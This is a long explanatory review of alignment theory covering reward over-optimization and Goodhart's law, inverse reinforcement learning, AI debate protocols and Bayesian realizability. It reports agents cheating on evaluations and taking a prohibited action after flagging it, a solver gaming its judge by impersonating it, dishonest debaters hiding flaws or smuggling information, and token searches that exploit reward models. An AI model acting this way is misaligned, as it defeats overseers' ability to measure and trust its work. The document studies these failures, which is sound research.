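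KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when this protects against errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which is how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

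Suppose a policy's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, however large t is. If the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the policy's divergence from the base model is about 0.013 for t = 1,000 and below 0.0001 for t = 1,000,000. The policy keeps its gain while the penalty for divergence almost vanishes. If the base model exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays close to 1 for both values of t, so the penalty does not vanish as t grows.

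Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the base model. When the errors cause the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, these policies can be no more useful than the base model. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such policies, and Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly. If the error and true utility are instead independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as developers relax the penalty on divergence.

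The independence of error and utility matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Both utility and error are light-tailed, and the average error is zero at every level of utility. But a score above 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response whose utility is that high. Selecting for very high scores therefore produces responses with a utility of at most about 1.

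El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that this discrepancy is independent of the goal and shows that the way it depends on the goal can also change the outcome.

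### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one they found 1 percent of the time would add about 13 to the divergence, because the sequence is so improbable, and only about 0.02 to the reward.

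This is fairly good evidence about those two models on those inputs. But it concerns the tail of the reward, which only suggests what the tail of the error looks like, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), likewise notes that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. It also describes a newer attack, TOMPA, that searches token sequences directly and finds nonsense to which reward models give abnormally high scores. Light tails on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence about what strong optimization would find.

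To test the effect of heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but stretches the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. With the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed during training. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses, quality rose and levelled off. In the example with a 1/t³ tail, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9 for t = 1,000 and 13.8 for t = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the policy moves further into the tail. The experiment supports the explanation of how the KL penalty fails, but it provides little evidence about how often the failure occurs in practice,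 because Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy themselves.

Over-optimization can happen without heavy tails. Hsu and colleagues had models answer maths and multiple-choice questions up to 1,024 times each and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. With more attempts, accuracy typically improved at first and then fell, even though the scores had an upper limit. They report "heavy" tails on some prompts, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum, which is not the property in Kwa's theorem. The automatic checks that developers now use to train agents often give only a pass or a fail, and a model can exploit such a reward even though it has no tail.

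### Does every imperfect proxy allow a catastrophe?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a result that sounds much worse in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, human values assign each state of the world a number between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that, for states drawn from some test distribution, the agent's values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. If the world is continuous, then however small α and β are, some value function meets this guarantee, yet an agent that optimizes it hard enough drives human value to its minimum.

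The proof takes the human value function and adds a narrow spike at the worst state, so that the agent rates this state highest. If the spike is narrow enough, testing rarely detects it. As in the example of 1,000 actions, but with a continuum of states, the proof relies on the gap between average and worst-case error. If training guaranteed an error of at most e in every state, the state the agent rates highest would be worth at least 1 − 2e to humans, which would rule out such a spike.

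The claim that any error allows a catastrophe also weakens in a finite world. If humans consider no state perfect, a single wrong score is enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, and it causes a collision after misjudging only the setting that makes the trains collide. But scores in this model can't exceed 1, so a bad state can't outrank states that humans consider perfect unless the agent underrates those too. If 999 of 1,000 states are perfect, a proxy can lead to catastrophe only if it assigns wrong scores to at least 999 states.

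A third version gives the agent all the attributes that humans care about but lets it weigh them differently than humans do. An agent running a restaurant that values both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might sacrifice all satisfaction for more meals. The harm this can cause depends on the worst of the outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

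Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned under a strict test. They don't prove how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. Attackers find nonsense that real reward models overrate, which suggests that these models do have spikes, so the open question is whether the trained system would ever reach them.

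The theorem also assumes unlimited optimization of the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defines the "objective satisfaction assumption" as the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. The paper gives three reasons why this assumption fails: the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best solution for those data. Any one of these falsifies the assumption, but because the assumption is exact, a model that falls only slightly short of the optimum also falsifies it.

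Because of these shortfalls, even a perfect reward would not guarantee a perfect agent. The shortfalls can also protect people from a bad reward, since an agent that optimizes a flawed proxy weakly may never reach the spike. Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. That is a reason for caution, but their further claim that severe failure is plausibly the default needs evidence about which errors training produces.

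### Testing on requirements held back from training

*Alignment via Generalization* proposes gathering some of this evidence by testing models on proxies they were not trained on. Developers write many specific requirements, each with its own measure of loss, set of situations and maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another the rate of collisions in hazardous situations. Developers train the model on some requirements and draw others at random for testing. Because each requirement has its own threshold, smoother driving on wide roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians.

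One theorem gives the number of tests needed to detect a model that misses too many requirements. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. If developers draw 600 requirements and test each on 35 fresh examples, a model that misses more than 1 percent of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 600. The result holds for models of any size or complexity and does not assume that the model is optimal.

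It assumes that developers stop changing the model before they draw the tests. If they use the results to improve the model or choose between versions, they need new tests. The draws must also be independent, and the distribution they come from must represent what people want. Even then, the model may badly fail up to 1 percent of requirements, and these could be the ones that matter most. Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the dangerous situations they have thought of. The paper leaves open when success on the training requirements will carry over to new ones.

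### Cheating by current agents

An agent cheats when it gets a good result by breaking the rules of its task, which is one way to exploit an imperfect measure of success. The theorems about flawed proxies are compatible with any rate of cheating, so only tests of real agents can show how common it is. But the cheating rate doesn't measure the error in the reward that trained the agent.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, none of which prompted models to cheat. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. According to The Decoder, every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, more capable models could do more harm because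 they may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

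## Inferring human values from unlimited behaviour

Developers who can't write down a good reward function may try to infer one from what people do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by taking a policy and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Economists estimate preferences from people's choices over time in much the same way, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at similar equations. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, whose developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

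A route planner can succeed without capturing what drivers really want, as long as people like the routes. An AI system that acts for someone in unfamiliar situations needs to know the person's actual preferences. The theorems below concern the harder task of inferring those preferences, and most of them assume that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the person's policy exactly.

### One policy, many rewards

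An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would act. It then searches for reward functions that would produce the observed behaviour under that model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes the three most common models. Under optimality, the person always takes one of the best actions. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the discounted total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, so their plans allow for their own later randomness.

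Suppose Maya can go to a party or stay in, and staying in is worth 0 to her. She goes 73 percent of the time. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the party must be worth 1, because e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. That total includes the day after, which she discounts by a factor of 0.9. She might mildly enjoy parties, at 1 for the evening and 0 for the day after, or she might love them, at 10 for the evening, and then have a hangover worth −10, since 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. She behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell which is true however many parties she goes to.

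Now the host starts serving stronger drinks, and the hangover lasts two days. If Maya has the first reward function, the party is still worth 1. If she has the second, it is worth 10 − 9 − 8.1 = −7.1, and she should stay in.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. With unlimited data and a correct Boltzmann or causal-entropy model, an observer can learn how the person ranks every policy in the original environment. But once the transition probabilities change, some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders. Changing the discount factor has the same effect wherever actions make a difference. A reward function is called *partially identifiable* when the data narrow it down but don't determine it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents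 from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar gap in what behaviour reveals about an agent's model of the world, and which actions an AI system might take after its environment shifts.

Most IRL algorithms pick one of the compatible reward functions arbitrarily and act as if it were true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests choosing the action whose worst loss across all of them is smallest. If Maya's two reward functions are the only candidates, an assistant's worst-case loss is 7.1 if it sends her to the party with the stronger drinks and 1 if it keeps her at home, so it should keep her at home. If even the best choice has a large worst-case loss, developers need more informative feedback, such as Maya's answer to a question about her hangovers.

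### Separating values from biases

So far the observer has known how Maya turns her preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows only the policy must infer both the reward function and the planner, and every possible reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner.

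If Maya now goes to every party, she may like parties, hate them and always choose badly, or have no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much regret this ambiguity can cause. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue that this preference doesn't help here. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. One pair close to that limit has a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs Maya's policy, and a reward of zero everywhere. Describing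 it takes the policy plus a few extra lines. In another pair that is nearly as simple, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing whatever Maya does. An assistant learns nothing useful about Maya from either pair.

An observer can also negate both the planner and the reward function in the true pair. A planner that minimizes the negated reward function behaves exactly like one that maximizes the original, and the two descriptions are about equally long. An observer who prefers simpler descriptions therefore still can't tell what Maya wants from its exact opposite.

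These results hold for any reasonable programming language, meaning one in which operations such as negation are short to write. They show that some bad pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complex. They argue that a pair most people would accept has to contain a lot of information about biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias, so the policy alone doesn't determine it.

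The conjecture is open to doubt. The shortest program for Maya's behaviour may work by computing what she wants and how she pursues it, in which case the true pair is as simple as any other. This may hold even if her values are complicated, because her behaviour is complicated too. The argument would also apply to physics, where a law that lists every event in history fits the data perfectly, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is useless.

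The comparison with physics is imperfect, though. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, choosing between them makes no practical difference. But it matters a lot whether an assistant gives Maya what she wants or the opposite. The negated pair also stays about as simple as the true one even if the conjecture is false.

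Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, which behaviour alone cannot establish. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The assumptions can be fairly weak. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) accepts that some are necessary but argues that we need not assume that people act perfectly optimally. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how rewards lead to behaviour from examples in which the reward is known. This assumes instead that people make the same kinds of mistakes in those examples as when pursuing their own goals.

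### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

If an observer has to assume a behavioural model, how accurate must that model be? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a model ε-robust to an error if an observer who relies on it is still guaranteed to infer a reward function within ε of the true one. They measure distance by how differently two reward functions rank policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means they are more or less unrelated. A small distance limits how much the observed person can lose if an assistant optimizes the inferred reward function.

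Let f be the assumed model and g the way the person really behaves, where each turns a reward function into a policy. For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, f is ε-robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R

for some transformation t that moves no reward function by more than ε. In words, the person must always behave as the model predicts for someone with nearly the same values. To see why this is enough, suppose the observer sees the policy g(R) and finds a reward function that produces it under f. The reward function t(R) produces it too. Under these two models, reward functions that produce the same policy also rank all policies identically, so the inferred one is at distance 0 from t(R) and therefore within ε of R. In the other direction, if f is robust, one can let t map each true reward function to the one the observer infers.

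Some errors are harmless by this test. If the observer has the wrong β, because Maya chooses more or less reliably than the observer thinks, the inferred reward function has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only kind of error that leaves the Boltzmann model's ranking of policies exactly right. An observer who only wants to know which policies are optimal can tolerate more error, as long as people take every action at least sometimes and take the best ones most often. Under the optimality model, no error is harmless by either standard.

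Any error in the discount factor, however small, fails the test. Suppose the observer assumes that Maya discounts by 0.9, but she really discounts by 0.89. The observer may infer that she gets −899 from the evening and 1,000 from the day after, which total −899 + 900 = 1 at a discount factor of 0.9. At her real discount factor, the total is −899 + 890 = −9, so an assistant that used this reward function would keep her at home. The reward of 1,000 magnifies the error of 0.01, and the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, none of the three models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Real observers would certainly make such errors, because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

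The same limit applies when the observer is wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery floor, on which a step to the right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so a step to the right earns an average of 1 under both. If both reverse the signs for moves to the left, they produce the same behaviour on this floor. Suppose the person has the second reward function, but the observer believes that the floor is dry and every step goes straight. The observer sees the person stepping right and infers that they like moving straight right, which they dislike.

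Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee chooses almost at random, as does someone who very slightly prefers coffee, so a tiny error can make one look like the other. Ruling out reward functions with small values doesn't prevent this, because large rewards can nearly cancel, as they did for Maya.

An observer may not notice any of these mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward inferred under a wrong behavioural model is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

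These are all worst-case results, so they may depend on preferences that nobody would ever have. If every day had to be worth between -10 and 10 to Maya, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would shift the value of the party by at most 0.1, and the observer would still correctly infer that she likes going. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions to avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the set must still contain the true one. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Accuracy may therefore decline gradually for the values people really have, even though it collapses in the worst case. Proving this would require another normative assumption, about which values people can have.

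### Choosing between two answers

Developers of language models mostly ask people to compare answers instead of watching how they live. The usual behavioural model for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, people choose A 73 percent of the time. Lazzati and Metelli treat a comparison as another kind of evidence that narrows the set of compatible reward functions.

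Comparisons avoid some of the problems of IRL, because developers decide what people compare. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, unlimited comparisons among the answers to a prompt determine their scores up to an additive constant. Someone who judges a finished answer as a whole also doesn't have to weigh rewards over time, so the theorem about discount factors matters less. The difficulty returns with agents, because a person who approves an agent's first action has to guess where it will lead. A developer who misjudges that guess is in the same position as the observer who thought the floor was dry.

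Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies fully to preference comparisons. If people tend to pick longer answers, they may value length, or they may mistake it for quality. A Bradley–Terry score rises with anything that makes people more likely to choose an answer. Developers who regard the preference for length as a bias have to supply that judgment themselves. Some comparisons come from AI models, and an accurate account of human mistakes wouldn't cover the models' mistakes.

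The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one set of scores describes everybody. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, although nobody is indifferent between them.

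Combining everyone's choices can also hide how much people care. Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B to 60 percent of people and 10 less to the other 40 percent. On average, A is worse by 3.4. But if everyone simply picks the answer they prefer, the fitted score puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise. Fitting separate scores for each group would recover the rankings in the first example, but it would not show how strongly the 40 percent object in this one. Developers would also still have to decide how to weigh one group against another.

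## Debate between AI systems that play at equilibrium

People often can't tell which of two answers is better when the answers are long proofs or large programs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue about the answer in front of a human judge. The scheme's guarantee applies only to debaters at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Developers hope training will reach that point.

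### Finding a lie by halving

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides who gave the most true, useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, and the hope is that this is enough to show who is right if both sides argue as well as possible. For this to work, lying must be harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test.

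"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with optimal play, debate lets a weak judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above, and her two counts must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about seven splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Counting the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits.

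The proof assumes that the judge always answers the simple final question correctly and that Bob knows which half contains the lie. No computer could count the primes in each half for numbers with hundreds of digits, but the proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.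 They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments.

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, even if both know it is there. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, the implication is false if A is true and true if A is false. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore wrong, but her opponent, Bob, doesn't know which. Alice can defend each claim the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims with one error among them. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims. If Bob picks a branch at random each time, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

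Barnes and Christiano believe that, for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could build a false argument whose flaw an honest opponent can't find. The honest opponent can only reply that there must be a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a true argument. Honest arguments were also long, and in some of them the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. The researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

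They conclude that a large argument is trustworthy only if random checking would find a flaw whenever its conclusion is wrong. The argument must either be short enough to check or have a conclusion that stays correct unless the argument has many flaws. Each of the two main repairs relies on one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater, Alice, to write out every step of her argument. If she has drafted a contract, for example, she justifies every passage. The other debater, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. Bob can check the steps one by one, so Alice can't rely on claims he can't examine. The honest debater's work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation,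 and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step, which pretrained models can do to some extent. A more demanding assumption is that the full argument exists in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Similarly, a physicist with long experience of similar problems may see at once how a problem will turn out, but need many pages to justify the answer to a layperson.

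### Arguments that survive small doubts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets Alice, the prover, leave most of the argument unwritten but gives Bob, the estimator, an easier job. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong. Bob's error is measured against his next estimate, or against human judgment in the last round.

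Suppose Alice presents 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, and Bob doesn't have to find the false subclaim.

A dishonest Bob can give the same reply to a true argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob insists that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He has rejected the conclusion outright, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains very little by exposing him. An honest prover needs an argument in which small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

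This property is called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with ones that combine many pieces of evidence, such as studies of a drug. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that more than half do. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least two of the eight are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly over every pair, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. Alice can pick any of the eight, show it is sound, and gain 0.25.

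Protection against false arguments doesn't require stability. The theorem shows that for any prover, Alice, there is an estimator, Bob, whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. She therefore can't exploit his errors, however obscure or delicate her argument is. When stability fails, the protocol still rejects false arguments but also rejects some true ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer, but she may not have one. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might check proofs by computer and use debate for other evidence.

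The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier preprint's definition of stability. The preprint used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which take each subclaim by itself. For example, the dishonest Bob with 100 subclaims has a marginal doubt of 1 percent about each, but if the first 99 are true, his account makes the last one certainly false. The preprint's condition covers only small conditional errors, so it doesn't apply to him. The corrected condition does, because all his marginal errors are small. Since it covers such cases, it is harder for an argument to meet for a given ρ.

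### How near is near enough

The theorem allows for imperfect play, within limits. It considers an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best response. If each debater is within α of its best possible payoff, and

α < ε/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the depth of the debate, then Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. For 90 percent accuracy, ε is 0.02. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, α has to be below about 0.00008, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1. At a depth of 10, it has to be below about 5 billionths. Stability can also fail on only that fraction of questions, and so can Alice's ability to answer the subclaims. The guarantee weakens gradually as the debaters depart from equilibrium, but in deep debates even a tiny departure can use up the whole allowance.

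The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the true answers, so it gives developers no way to train him. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For the 12 drug studies, that factor is about 69 billion.

Ordinary training may also move away from an equilibrium. In a much simpler game, Alice chooses a number x, Bob chooses a number y, and Bob pays Alice x times y. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Suppose they start near 0 and repeatedly take simultaneous gradient steps, so that x becomes x + 0.1y and y becomes y − 0.1x. They circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5 percent with each step. After 1,000 steps, it is about 145 times their starting distance.

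Irving and colleagues describe how debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Once both learn to be honest, they no longer meet lies and forget how to expose them, so one can start lying again and win for a while. Self-play worked for Go, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that it must converge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating one debater, Bob, several times for every update to the other, Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best response.

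### Training language models to debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model, which they did not update, acted as judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

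To test whether the debaters had converged, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The solver improved for roughly the first 40 percent of training and the critic for the first 25 percent. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging evidence of convergence, but equilibrium also requires that neither debater could gain by switching to any other strategy, including ones that training never tried. The critic had unused ability. When the researchers trained it on correct labels, it learned to classify solutions accurately, though it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

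The judge's bias toward long critiques was a more serious problem. In early experiments, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. If a judge has such a bias, the best strategy is to exploit it, so training closer to equilibrium can make the debates worse. Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

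Other experiments also suggest that the judge has to be good enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, and found that debate helped only when the judge's ability was above a threshold. Human judges may do better than the models that replace them in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference and proposes panels of several judges.

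In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training learns, and argue that the small scale of the experiment isn't the only cause. But their models had about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations. They also trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger model, whereas the estimator in the theorem tries to minimize the prover's reward. The result shows that good incentives don't guarantee successful training, but it gives little evidence about whether larger models would fail in the same way.

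### Questions the debaters did not train on

Even at equilibrium, the guarantee holds only on average over the questions used in training. It allows wrong answers on a small share of them, and it doesn't cover questions of a different kind. Irving and colleagues say debate isn't designed to handle those different questions, and they expect developers to need other methods for them. The experiment with Gemini doesn't test such questions, because its new problems came from the same dataset as the training problems.

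Developers also have to decide whether to keep the critic, Bob, after training. In the original proposal, Alice can answer alone, so nobody challenges her if she behaves differently on an unfamiliar question. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob stays, and users trust Alice's answer unless he objects. No human takes part in that exchange, and the question may be as unfamiliar to Bob as to Alice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore relies on experiments as well as theorems.

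A debate can produce a correct answer and still be harmful. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win while using small biases in its statements to convey information unrelated to the question.

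## A set of hypotheses that contains the truth

Theorems about how AI systems learn about the world usually assume realizability. For a Bayesian learner, this means that the true description of the world has a positive prior probability.

### What a positive prior guarantees

Let P be the true distribution and w its prior probability. The learner predicts with M, the average of all its hypotheses weighted by their priors. Since P is one term in that average and no term is negative, M(x) ≥ w × P(x) for any sequence of observations x. Taking logarithms gives

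−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w)

The left side measures the learner's total surprise at what it has seen. However long the learning goes on, this total can exceed that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/w), which is about 13.8 when the prior w is one in a million. Predictions worse than that person's add to the excess on average, so they have to become rarer or less bad over time. If w is zero, ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

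Misleading data is also unlikely to push the posterior of a true hypothesis close to zero. If P is true, the expected value of M/P is at most 1 at every step, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50. If a true hypothesis has a prior of one half, the chance that its posterior ever falls below 1 percent is therefore at most 2 percent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that Bayesian predictions converge to the truth even when the future differs from the past, as long as the hypothesis class contains the truth. The argument doesn't need i.i.d. data or an MDP. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth in order to bound the probability that an AI system's action does harm.

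### Becoming certain of the wrong rate of harm

Suppose an action causes harm half the time, but the learner considers only two rates, 0.3 and 0.8, each with a prior of one half. Every harmful outcome multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8, and every harmless one multiplies them by 0.7/0.2. The average change in the log-odds per observation is

½ ln(0.3/0.8) + ½ ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.136

After 100 observations the expected log-odds are about 13.6, or odds of roughly 800,000 to 1. There is still about a 10 percent chance that an unusual run of harm leaves the learner favouring 0.8. After 1,000 observations that chance is below 1 in 10,000.

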